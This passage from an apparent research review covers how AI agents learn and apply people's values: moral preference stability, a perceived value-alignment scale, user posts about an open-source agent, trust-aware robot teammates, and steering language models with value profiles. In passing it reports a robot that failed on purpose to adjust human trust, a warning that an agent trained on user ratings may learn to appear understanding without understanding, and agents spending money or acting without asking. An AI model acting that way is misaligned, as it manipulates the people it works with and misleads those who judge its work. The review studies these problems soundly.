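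People's choices also vary from day to day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants saw 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered. The larger of the two studies analysed data from 52 people.

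On the three easy pairs, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs, this fell to 86–88%, and 50% would mean no consistency. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because on the controversial pairs participants took longer over their unusual answers (a median of eight seconds) than over their usual ones (six seconds).

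A better explanation is that some choices were nearly ties. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers. It gives every feature a weight, adds up each patient's weighted features to get a priority score, and turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

log(probability of choosing A ÷ probability of choosing B) = A's score − B's score

If the scores are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either patient. With a difference of 2, the person chooses A about 88% of the time. On the controversial pairs, people were indeed less consistent when their two scores were close. Similarly, a crew leader whose rate is 2.6 minutes per percentage point of risk, just above the 2.5 at which the advice changes, might send the drone on Monday and go straight in on Tuesday with no real change in priorities.

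Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, only slightly more than the 74% or so for models of different people. Part of the disagreement between a person's two models comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers. Even when simulated participants applied one fixed rule without error, their models agreed only 88% to 89% of the time. The researchers take the gap between 80% and that figure as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. The gap could also arise if people's priorities are steady but their answers to close calls vary at random.

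The form of the model can be wrong as well. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people in the US about kidney decisions. Ten used thresholds or other rules in which an extra unit of a feature did not always count the same. Some simplified hard cases by ignoring features. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six lacked confidence in their judgements. The rescue agent's single exchange rate would misdescribe a leader who will wait for any useful information until the trapped person's air runs low, but no longer. An agent that only watches choices may average across them and miss such a limit, but it has some chance of discovering the limit if it can ask for reasons.

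### How people react to the agent

Users can judge an agent's behaviour without being able to state the value it violates. Their corrections are the most direct evidence of these judgments, but they are incomplete. *Co-Constructing Alignment* found that users varied in how willing and able they were to intervene, so an agent that treats silence as approval will learn mostly from the users who correct it.

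A questionnaire about the agent can cover the others. Hegemann and colleagues built their Perceived Value Alignment Scale for this purpose, starting with 1,429 items from questionnaires on related subjects such as teamwork and shared understanding. They reworded the items to fit any system, then removed duplicates and irrelevant ones, leaving 274. Seven experts rated the relevance of each item, which reduced the list to 106. Then 607 people from the US and UK each saw one of six scenarios, such as a robot enforcing health goals against its user's wishes, and rated all 106 items.

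The researchers looked for groups of statements that people answered in similar ways. They settled on two groups and kept the 15 statements that clearly belonged to one or the other. They dropped two more after a test on a separate sample of 259 people, leaving 13. Eight measure value understanding, or whether the agent seems to grasp what matters to the user (for example, it "knows why I prefer a certain action"). Five measure value manifestation, or whether the agent's actions reflect what matters to the user (for example, it "led me away from what I wanted"). Users rate each statement from 1 to 5, and the overall score is the average of the two group scores. There are no norms yet, so a score of 3.8 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the score of another agent or an earlier version.

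Problems with the two components can require different fixes. A crew leader might feel that the rescue agent understands the crew's caution but still reject its actions, perhaps because it can't control the drone well enough. If the leader likes the agent's decisions but doesn't feel understood, better explanations may help.

However, the wording may explain part of this division. All eight understanding statements are positive and all five manifestation statements are negative, and people often answer negative statements differently whatever the topic. The only positive statement originally in the manifestation group was one of the two that the researchers dropped based on the second sample. But scores on the two components did change by different amounts when the researchers changed an agent's behaviour. A self-driving car that made a risky left turn scored much worse than a careful one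 on manifestation (d = 0.81), but only slightly worse on understanding (d = 0.24).

A low score also doesn't show that values are the problem. In another test, a travel agent planned a trip to London, Ontario, for a user who wanted London, England, and ignored the user's budget. Its manifestation score fell sharply (d = 0.96), although choosing the wrong city is a factual mistake. Manifestation also correlated at 0.67 with ratings of the agent's reliability and competence. A crew could therefore give a rescue agent low marks because it overestimates hazards, and a designer might then change its values when its hazard estimates need correcting.

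An agent can also score highly without sharing the crew's values. One rescue agent that accepts three minutes of delay per point of risk and another that accepts five will both recommend the drone in the original example, so the crew has no grounds for rating them differently. The crew could tell them apart only in a case where the delay per point of risk falls between three and five minutes. Hegemann and colleagues suggest that developers might eventually use the scale as a training signal, but warn that an agent trained to raise its score may learn to appear understanding without actually understanding. They recommend pairing the scale with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression.

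### What users of a working agent write about

The scale's scenarios were short videos and texts, and its statements don't identify which values are at stake. Complaints and praise from people who use an agent every day can help address both limitations. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp. A language model selected first-person accounts from 1.1 million posts and comments written between January and April 2026. GPT-5 mini then labelled each account with the main value at stake, the part of the agent involved, and whether the value was met. This gave 73,093 posts and 21 values, and the researchers sorted the values into six groups.

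The table's last column shows which part of the agent came up unusually often in each group, compared with its share of all posts.

| Value group | What is at stake | Value met | Unusually common topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | The user's own goals and peace of mind while the agent acts | 77% | Changes to files and data (2.3 times) |
| Reviewability | Seeing, approving and answering for what the agent does | 54% | Human oversight (9.2 times) |
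| Affordable operation | Money and resources used | 48% | Tracking what a task consumes (4.2 times) |
| Dependable operation | Whether the agent keeps working and can be repaired | 47% | Error handling (3.7 times) |
| Bounded reach | What the agent may access | 44% | Access to files, accounts and networks (5.7 times) |
| Equitable access | Who is able to use the agent at all | 43% | Installation and login (3.9 times) |

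The underlying language model was the most common topic, at 26% of posts, but it did not distinguish any group from the others. Ma and colleagues conclude that users' values mainly concern the conditions they set for the agent's work, especially what it may spend, what it may access and when it must ask. In posts about tracking consumption, 35% of values were met, the lowest rate for any part of the agent. One user found that the agent was running up charges by checking 48 times a day whether anything was scheduled.

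Results for oversight were more mixed. The value was met 68% of the time in posts about approval steps and other points where a user could intervene, but 29% of the time in posts about the work of supervising the agent. Users disliked having to approve the same step again, or finding that a request had appeared on a screen nobody was watching.

Part of this pattern follows from the categories themselves. A post about affordability will nearly always concern what the agent consumes, and a post labelled as describing a burden is unlikely to report that a value was met. The agent's own performance also left some people dissatisfied. Among posts that reported an outcome, the largest group concerned dependable operation, and more than half of that group described an unmet value.

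Still, a ranking of Schwartz's values would leave out some of what the posts describe. A crew leader could agree exactly with the rescue agent about risk and delay, yet be furious when it uses the last charged battery or launches the drone without asking. A usable profile therefore needs limits and permissions as well as priorities. For spending, Ma and colleagues recommend a ceiling that the agent cannot exceed, because an alert arrives after the money is spent. They also suggest that an approval last as long as the user intended, so that the agent doesn't keep reopening the decision.

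The percentages are less dependable than the list of concerns. OpenClaw had been public for only a few months, so the people posting were early adopters, and people tend to post when something goes very well or very badly. One person could also account for many posts. Human coders checked GPT-5 mini's labels on 400 posts, but the researchers had used the same posts to develop the categories, and the coders could see the model's labels before deciding. Accuracy was at least 90% for every type of label, but the model's macro-F1, a score that gives rare categories equal weight (1 is perfect), was as low as 0.60, so the figures for uncommon values are uncertain.

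The study also assigned only one value to each post. If a user wrote that the agent was worth its cost because it saved hours of work, the coding recorded either the cost or the time, but not the trade-off between them. A designer can learn from the study that spending limits belong in a profile, but not how much a given user would pay to save an hour.

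## Can an agent learn a teammate's priorities while they work together?

An agent can estimate how a person trades off two goals by watching what they choose when the two conflict. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Shreyas Bhat, Joseph Lyons, Cong Shi and Jessie Yang tested this with a simulated reconnaissance mission. A soldier searches a series of buildings, some of which contain armed attackers. Before each search, a drone reports how likely a threat is, and an agent recommends either going straight in or sending an armoured vehicle first. The vehicle prevents injury but takes time to deploy. The person makes the final decision.

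The person and the agent each judge the result by a reward, which is a weighted sum of two losses:

reward = −(health weight × health lost) − (time weight × time lost)

The two weights add up to 1, so the health weight alone describes the trade-off. Someone with a health weight of 0.8 values a unit of health four times as much as a unit of time. The researchers treat neither party's weights as correct, so they can ask what happens when the parties' weights differ.

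### A model of trust and choice

Because the agent can only advise, it needs to predict whether the person will follow its advice. It uses a trust model that Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) had earlier tested on people in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*. The model represents trust as a number between 0 and 1, drawn from a beta distribution with one running total for the agent's successes and another for its failures. Average trust is the success total divided by the sum of the two. If both totals start at 2, average trust is 0.5. A success that adds 1 would raise it to 0.6, while a failure that adds 2 would instead lower it to 0.33. The starting totals and the amounts added vary from person to person.

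Advice counts as a success if it turned out at least as well as the alternative would have, judged by the person's own weights. Because the result depends on what was in the building, cautious advice counts as a failure whenever the building is empty, even if the caution was sensible.

The model of choice assumes that a person sometimes follows advice simply out of trust, and otherwise compares the options for themselves:

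chance of following the advice = trust + (1 − trust) × q

Here q is the chance that the person would have chosen the recommended option unaided. It depends on the difference in expected reward, much like the Bradley-Terry model of choices between kidney patients:

log(q ÷ (1 − q)) = κ × (expected reward of the recommended option − expected reward of the other)

The rationality coefficient κ sets how reliably people choose the option that is better by their own weights. When κ is zero, they choose at random.

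The agent combines these pieces in a trust-aware Markov decision process, a method for planning a series of decisions in which the person's current trust affects what happens next. When it chooses its advice, it considers both the reward at this building and the effect on trust at later ones. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) used this kind of planning for a robot that helped people clear a table, with 201 participants in simulation and 20 working with a real robot. The robot moved low-risk objects first to build trust, and it sometimes failed on purpose to adjust how much people trusted it. The researchers concluded that maximising trust does not always give the best team performance.

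### Inferring a health weight from one choice

To learn the person's health weight, the agent uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for actions that earn it. The inverse method starts from actions and looks for the reward that would explain them. The agent gives each possible health weight a probability, then revises these probabilities after every choice:

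new probability of a weight ∝ chance of the observed choice under that weight × old probability

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the health weight is either 0.3 or 0.8, and the agent considers the two equally likely. The chance of a threat is 0.7, an unprotected encounter reduces health by 10 units, and using the vehicle takes 10 units of time. Trust is 0.5 and κ is 1. The agent advises going in unprotected.

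| | Health weight 0.3 | Health weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward of going in unprotected | −0.3 × 10 × 0.7 = −2.1 | −0.8 × 10 × 0.7 = −5.6 |
| Expected reward of sending the vehicle | −0.7 × 10 = −7 | −0.2 × 10 = −2 |
| Chance of going in unprotected without advice (q) | 0.993 | 0.027 |
| Chance of rejecting the advice | 0.5 × 0.007 = 0.004 | 0.5 × 0.973 = 0.487 |
| Chance of accepting the advice | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.993 = 0.996 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.513 |

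If the person rejects the advice and sends the vehicle, the probability that their weight is 0.8 rises from 0.5 to 0.487 ÷ (0.487 + 0.004), or about 0.99. If they accept, it falls only to 0.513 ÷ (0.513 + 0.996), or about 0.34, because a person who cares a lot about health could still have accepted out of trust in the agent.

Higher trust makes acceptance even less informative. With trust at 0.9, an acceptance lowers the probability only to 0.47, whereas with no trust it would lower it to 0.03. Rejection is equally informative at any level of trust below 1, because the factor (1 − trust) appears in both weights and cancels out. An agent that people trust therefore has trouble discovering from their agreement that its priorities differ from theirs.

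The jump to 0.99 also depends on κ. If κ were 0.2, so that people often chose against their own weights, the same rejection would raise the probability only to 0.71. An agent that overestimates how consistent people are will therefore draw firm conclusions from a single mistaken choice. The real system considers many possible weights and uses the average of its distribution over them as its estimate.

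### When different priorities cost trust

Bhat and colleagues first tried the system on simulated people, whose changes in trust were modeled on estimates from the earlier experiment. They varied the health weights of the person and the agent, and ran missions with a 0.3 or 0.7 chance of a threat at each building. Trust fell when a cautious person worked with a risk-taking agent, or the reverse, and it fell much more in the high-risk missions. In low-risk missions, even an agent whose weights were quite different from the person's could keep fairly high trust.

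The link between misaligned advice and lower trust is close to an assumption of the simulation, because the model raises trust only when advice serves the simulated person's weights. The effect of risk also follows from how the model scores advice. If a building turns out to be empty, going in unprotected was the better choice whatever the person's weights, because the vehicle would only have wasted time. If there was an attacker inside, anyone with a health weight above 0.5 would have preferred the vehicle. People with different priorities therefore judge the advice differently only where there was a threat, and a low-risk mission has few such buildings.

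The same scoring rule caused matching to fail in one case. When both the person and the agent were extremely cautious, trust was generally low, especially in the safer missions. The agent kept recommending the vehicle, but the buildings kept turning out to be empty, so its advice looked overcautious even to a person with exactly the same priorities.

The researchers then compared an agent that adopted its estimate of the person's health weight with one that kept its own at 0.5. Simulated people with health weights below 0.5 trusted the two agents about equally. Those with weights above 0.5 lost trust in the fixed agent but not in the adaptive one. But the fixed agent was a weak baseline. With a health weight of 0.5, going in unprotected has the higher expected reward unless a threat is certain, so the agent gave risky advice throughout.

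### Two studies with people

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with students at the University of Michigan. Participants played the mission as a 3D computer game and had 25 minutes to search 40 buildings. Deploying the vehicle took about 15 seconds, and participants lost 5 points of health if they met an attacker without it. After every building, they moved a slider to show how much they trusted the agent's recommendations.

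Each person completed three missions with three different agents, in varying order. The non-learner assumed that the person shared its weights. The non-adaptive learner estimated the person's weights and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but still based its advice on its own weights. The adaptive learner also estimated the person's weights, but adopted them as its own. Comparing the non-adaptive learner with the other two can show whether any benefit comes from having a better model of the person or from acting on their priorities.

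The two experiments differed in the agent's prior, the probabilities it gives to possible weights before seeing the person make any choices. The first experiment, with 30 people, used an informed prior. The researchers had run the learning method on data from earlier participants in the same game and averaged the results, and this average leaned towards protecting health. The second, with 24 people, used an uninformed prior, under which every weight was equally likely. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by the same researchers, also reports the second experiment, so it isn't a replication.

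| Average result | Informed prior, non-learner | Informed prior, adaptive | Uninformed prior, non-learner | Uninformed prior, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Trust at the end (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the agent (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 3.58 |
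| Workload (0 to 100) | 36.9 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

With the uninformed prior, adapting to a person's priorities raised average trust from 0.42 to 0.65. Estimating those priorities without acting on them raised it only to 0.45. Participants also reported less frustration with the adaptive agent and felt they were performing better.

Their performance was not significantly better, however. The researchers measured it by the health and time remaining at the end of the mission, weighted by the preferences each participant had stated beforehand. The adaptive agent's lead of about six points could easily be chance in a study of 24 people whose scores varied this much, though a study this small could also miss a real improvement. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the drone's report usually gave participants enough information to decide for themselves.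 They made similar choices with all three agents, and only the adaptive one learned to recommend what they would have chosen anyway.

If that is right, the higher trust came largely from agreement, and the advice had little chance to improve anyone's decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) similarly found that people's preferences among AI partners did not depend significantly on how well the partners performed. Participants favoured partners that let them make a meaningful contribution.

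With the informed prior, adaptation made no significant difference to trust, agreement, workload or performance. The agents started with roughly the right priorities, so they had little to learn. Even the least trusted of the three averaged 0.71 for trust, above the 0.65 that the adaptive agent reached from an uninformed start. These averages come from different groups of people, and the researchers did not test the difference between them, but it suggests that a well-chosen default can increase trust more than learning during a mission does.

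### Whether adapting makes an agent harder to predict

In the first experiment, the adaptive agent did worse than the non-learner on one measure, how much participants intended to rely on it (3.70 versus 4.34 on the seven-point scale). Bhat and colleagues suggest that even small adjustments may have made it seem unpredictable, and they cite research on the importance of anticipating what a teammate will do. A crew leader who has learned that the rescue agent sends the drone whenever the risk exceeds a certain level would have to relearn that rule each time the agent revised its weights.

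The explanation is plausible but untested. Participants filled in a nine-question trust questionnaire after each mission, but the researchers reported only the overall score, not a separate rating of how predictable each agent seemed. Reliance was the only one of the seven main measures that differed significantly. If the measures were independent and adaptation had no effect, about 30% of such experiments would produce at least one significant result by chance. The measures are related, so the true figure is probably lower, but the result still needs to be replicated.

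A better test would measure predictability separately from trust, as *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) did in a driving study. Participants used a steering wheel and pedals to drive alongside an autonomous vehicle, then rated how much they trusted it and how well they could anticipate its next move. Collecting both ratings in the reconnaissance game would help show whether people find an adaptive agent harder to anticipate and are therefore less willing to rely on it.

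The choice of participants probably helped the informed prior. It came from people in the same population playing the same game, and Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a prior this accurate would be harder to build for a more varied group. A prior drawn from one group can also fit another badly. Most people in this game lean towards protecting health, so an average describes them fairly well. If a task divided people more evenly between two priorities, the average might describe hardly anyone, and learning from each person could be more useful.

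### Priorities that change, and choices that mislead

The reconnaissance agent assumes that each person has one fixed health weight for the whole mission. *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and lets the weights depend on the state of the mission. A soldier who has already lost most of their health, for instance, may start to care more about protecting what remains. The researchers estimated these changing weights from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In simulation, the agent with changing weights produced better trust and team performance than the agent with fixed weights, especially when missions passed through a wider range of situations. The researchers have not yet tested this result on people working with the agent.

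People's choices can reflect how they perceive a risk as well as how much they care about it. Suppose the drone reports a 10% chance of a threat. With the losses in the worked example, only someone with a health weight above 0.91 should send the vehicle. A person whose weight is 0.8 but who treats a 10% chance as if it were 30% would also send it, because at 30% the weight needed falls to 0.77. An agent that assumes this person treats the chance as 10% will overestimate how much they value health.

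*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) compared the standard model, which assumes people choose slightly inconsistently, with one that allowed for such distortions. The second model predicted people's risky choices more accurately. A robot that used it to help people stack cups into a tower also finished sooner and moved more safely, because it got in their way less often.

*Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (Smith and Zhang, 2025) extended the idea to partners whose attitude to risk is unknown at the start. In simulation, an agent that inferred this attitude coordinated better and was more predictable than one that assumed its partner was rational. Adapting therefore doesn't have to make an agent harder to predict, at least for a simulated partner.

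The same two researchers tested what happens when the inference is wrong, in a paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They analysed data from 38 people, who each played seven games in which they had to pursue a target together with a robot. To make some participants cautious, the researchers told them they faced a high chance of a large penalty. They told the others there was a low chance of a small one. The robot had learned to work with either a cautious or a risk-seeking partner. When it was paired with the other kind, the team earned less reward and completed fewer tasks, and participants found the robot less trustworthy. The mismatch also moved teams' behaviour away from the person's preference, so teams with a cautious person took more risks.

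Unlike the reconnaissance studies, this experiment found a clear effect on performance, probably because the robot acted alongside the person. In a joint pursuit, the person cannot succeed if the robot goes the wrong way, whereas a soldier can ignore bad advice and lose nothing. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports a similar result from a study with 119 participants. An agent that adapted to each new partner's strategy earned higher team scores than two alternatives, and people trusted it more than one of them. But two people with the same priorities may use different strategies, and the caution in Smith and Zhang's games came from what participants had heard about the penalties, so neither result shows that learning someone's lasting values improves performance.

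### Language models as learners

Because a single number describes each person, the reconnaissance agent can apply Bayes' rule exactly. Language models deal with preferences that are harder to list, and they do not automatically update their estimates this well. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they update with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then saw which one the user preferred. The users differed in how much they cared about departure time, duration, stops and price.

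An exact Bayesian assistant chose correctly 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024, stayed at 37%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The best of the eight models reached 58%, and human participants in the assistant's role reached 47%. None of these models is recent. When the researchers trained Gemma to imitate the Bayesian assistant, including its mistakes, Gemma's accuracy after five rounds rose to 76%. Training on the correct answers raised it only to 61%. A correct answer in the first round often depends on facts about the user that nobody could yet know, whereas the Bayesian assistant's guess reflects the evidence so far.

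*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined Gemma's internal activations after each kind of training to see whether a model that imitates good guesses also keeps track of what the user wants. The version trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, against 69% for the version trained on correct answers. The Bayesian-trained version's middle layers also encoded estimates of the user's preferences that were closer to the assistant's. Altering these estimates changed its recommendations accordingly, but only to some extent. The model therefore seems to use an estimate of the user, as the reconnaissance agent does, but less completely.

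*HyperTrace* (2026) keeps the estimate in plain language that a person could read. The system holds several weighted hypotheses about the user, such as a preference for more cautious wording, and scores the available replies under each one. When the user picks a reply, the hypotheses under which it scored well gain weight. The system skips greetings, typos and requests for clarification because they are weak evidence of preferences. The reconnaissance agent similarly learns little when someone who trusts it agrees with it.

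Two recent evaluations suggest caution about long collaborations. *BayesBench* (2026) asked seven models to infer what type of film viewer a user was and predict the user's ratings. Larger models inferred more from the evidence, but their predictions still weren't well calibrated. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models updated their beliefs about another player in an approximately Bayesian way early in a game, but did so less well as the game went on. A model that works with someone for months may therefore need a separate record of its estimates of that person's priorities.

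Users can tell an agent what they want, but they are not always good at this. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted their choices in 13 new pairs. It was right 74% of the time when given the earlier choices and 71% when given the instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. The difference is small, and for about a quarter of participants the instructions led to better predictions. But participants could not tell which method suited them, and chose the more accurate agent only about half the time.

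### When a person's priorities do not suit the task

Even if an agent estimates a person's values perfectly, it's still an open question whether the agent should adopt them. Bhat and colleagues note that a person's values may not be the best for the job. They advise against full alignment with someone who is extremely risk-averse, because it could reduce both team performance and trust, and suggest looking for a middle ground. For example, a rescue leader who cannot bear any risk to the crew might wait for the drone at every building while trapped people run out of air, and an agent that had adopted this leader's priorities would recommend each delay.

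A priority learned in one setting can also do harm in another. A user who once asked for short answers presumably still wants a warning about carbon monoxide when deciding where to set up a generator. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five language models on 100 everyday decisions like this one, varying only what the model remembered about the user. Adding the note "Prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of answers that left out critical information from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. At least 78% of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

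Preferences that the models inferred had a smaller effect. After an unrelated chat in which the user mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers and forms, four of the five models left out critical information 5 to 14 percentage points more often. Some of this increase came from having any earlier chat. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro left out clearly more after the chat with the remark than after the same chat without it.

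Cahyono also tested two remedies when the model remembered that the user was anxious and liked brevity, and the user asked for a simple answer. Telling the model never to omit important information mostly led it to admit that it had left something out. The second remedy had the model first list what anyone in the user's situation needed to know, without seeing the user's profile, and only then adapt the answer to the user. This restored more of the missing information in four of the five models. A rescue agent could work the same way, reporting the hazard and the trapped person's remaining air before applying what it has learned about the leader's tolerance for risk.

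## How is a value profile built into a language model agent?

The reconnaissance agent's health weight is part of the reward it maximises, so changing that number changes its advice. A language model has no comparable setting, because none of its billions of parameters stands for security or achievement on its own. A designer who has a user's questionnaire scores therefore still needs a way to make the model act on them.

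Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compared several ways of building a value profile into a model that gives personal advice. The profiles came from people who completed the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire, which gives a centred score for each of 19 values. One person ranked achievement, self-direction and control over resources highest, and gave caring for others about average importance. The researchers paired this profile with a dilemma about whether to accept a funded six-month residency to document street vendors. Accepting would mean leaving three older neighbours who rely on the person for medicine deliveries, and a sister with newborn twins. The unmodified model recommended staying at home.

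### Selecting the values that a question raises

The system first asks a language model to rate how relevant each of the 19 values is to the question, as 1 (central), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none), and combines this with the profile:

priority for this question = user's centred score × relevance

Suppose the person scores 1.4 on achievement, 1.3 on resources, 1.2 on self-direction and 0.1 on caring, and the residency question gets relevance ratings of 1, 0.5, 1 and 1. Multiplying each score by its rating gives priorities of 1.4, 0.65, 1.2 and 0.1. The system keeps the top two values, here achievement and self-direction. If no value is relevant, it leaves the model unchanged.

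The relevance ratings are the same for every user, although people may disagree about which values are relevant to a question. Someone who saw the medicine deliveries mainly as a matter of safety might object to a system that rated security as irrelevant.

### Three ways to apply them

Targeted prompting adds a few sentences to the model's instructions. These sentences define the two selected values and state that the user holds them strongly. They also name up to two relevant values that the user ranks below their own average, to indicate what the model should give up.

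Activation steering changes the model's internal computation as it writes. Each layer of a language model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. For each value, the researchers ran the model on about 137 pairs of short replies, one expressing the value and one not, and extracted the main direction in which the activations differed. This direction is the value's steering vector. The system then adds the vectors for the selected values in a band of middle and later layers:

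new activations = old activations + strength × (achievement vector + self-direction vector)

The model's parameters do not change. Adding the two vectors assumes that they do not interfere with each other, an assumption that may fail when the values conflict.

LoRA-DPO uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, that adjusts some of the model's large grids of numbers. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million numbers. Instead of retraining all of them, LoRA learns two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. The two thin grids hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% as many as the full grid.

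Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the training method that sets those numbers. It uses pairs of replies to the same question, one preferred and one rejected, and compares the adapted model with the original:

margin = log(new probability of preferred ÷ old probability) − log(new probability of rejected ÷ old probability)

Training adjusts the adapter to increase this margin, with diminishing returns once the margin is large. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one adapter per value, always marking the reply that expressed that value as the preferred one, and combined the adapters for the two selected values. The model told the person to take the residency with each of the three methods.

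### How well the methods worked

The researchers had language models write and screen 1,501 dilemmas that each set two values against each other. They used most of these for training and tuning, and kept 132 for the final test. They paired each of the 132 with 152 profiles, which they chose from a nationally representative survey of 959 Americans to be as varied as possible. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024.

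GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each reply expressed each value. The match with the user is the Spearman correlation between these ratings and the user's scores on the relevant values, which is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if there is no relation. GPT-4o separately rated how well each reply's reasoning supported its recommendation, and was told to ignore which side the reply took.

| What the system used | Match with the user's values | Reasoning (1 to 5) |
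|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| Activation steering and targeted prompt | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| LoRA-DPO | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| LoRA-DPO and targeted prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic details added almost nothing. The targeted prompt gave the model less information than the full profile but scored better on both measures, so selecting the relevant values helped more than describing the user completely. How much an adapter adds depends on the model. With Qwen3-8B, the targeted prompt alone reached 0.54, and LoRA-DPO raised this only to 0.59.

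The strongest method lowered reasoning quality by about 0.6 points, according to GPT-4o's ratings. When 52 people rated a sample of the replies, the gap was only about 0.2 points (4.10 against 3.88). Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that GPT-4o gave some replies lower scores because of their values, despite its instructions. The human ratings are weak evidence either way, because people who rated the same reply barely agreed (a weighted kappa of 0.10, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

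People also noticed less personalisation than the correlations suggest. In another study, 51 participants rated how strongly replies expressed particular values. The targeted prompt raised their ratings of the selected values only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. The researchers did not repeat this check with activation steering or LoRA-DPO, so the largest gains in the table are based on GPT-4o-mini's ratings.

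Results also varied with the user's top value. With LoRA-DPO and the targeted prompt, the match rose from 0.24 in the unmodified model to 0.61 for people who cared most about preserving nature, and from −0.04 to 0.41 for those who cared most about dominance, meaning power over others. The dominance group gained more (0.45 against 0.37), although Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that steering is harder when it runs against a model's cautious, prosocial defaults. That group still ended up behind, so a designer who reported only improvements would miss that its match was the worst.

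### Profiles that a user can read

A table of 19 scores is fairly easy to inspect. The user can see that the system chose achievement and self-direction for the residency question, and can object to that choice or to the scores behind it. The user can still do this when the system applies the values through a steering vector or an adapter that nobody can read.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, replace the scores with a short description in ordinary language. One language model reads some of a person's past judgements, such as which comments they found toxic, and writes down values that would explain them. Another model sees only this description and predicts the person's other judgements. To find out how much the description loses, the researchers compare it with the original examples:

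share kept = prediction error removed by the description ÷ prediction error removed by the examples

If the examples reduce the error from 1.00 to 0.90 and the description reduces it to 0.93, the description has kept 70% of the useful information. The best descriptions kept more than 70% on all four large datasets. They also predicted people's judgements better than demographics did, except in a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation was very informative.

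A user can correct such a profile by rewriting a sentence, and the predictions shifted with the meaning of the text. The user may still approve a description that sounds right but gives the wrong reason for their choices. The test also used fixed ratings, which are easier to score than open-ended advice.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) trades readable profiles for fewer questions. The system summarises a person's survey answers as 32 numbers, with an estimate of how uncertain each one is. A small network then turns the numbers into a steering vector for that person, so nobody has to define a vector for each value in advance. The system uses the uncertainty estimates to pick the question whose answer should most improve its other predictions, and it stops when the remaining questions are unlikely to improve them much.

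On the World Values Survey, a large international poll, the system stopped after about 8 of 131 questions. Those answers improved its predictions of a person's other answers by 94% as much as the whole questionnaire would have. With every answer available, it was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than a model that had the answers in its prompt, but no better on the questions that divided people most. On a second survey, steering lowered accuracy by 3.7 points where the user held the majority view, because it sometimes pulled the model away from an answer that was already right.

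The 32 numbers have no labels. Xu and colleagues found that the strongest direction in the steering vectors ran from secular to religious and traditional views, and the steered model placed new respondents along it fairly accurately (r = 0.73). A designer could show users their position along this direction, but they would have trouble spotting an error elsewhere in the profile. The practical way to correct such an error is to change or add a survey answer.

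### Whether reward models follow a profile

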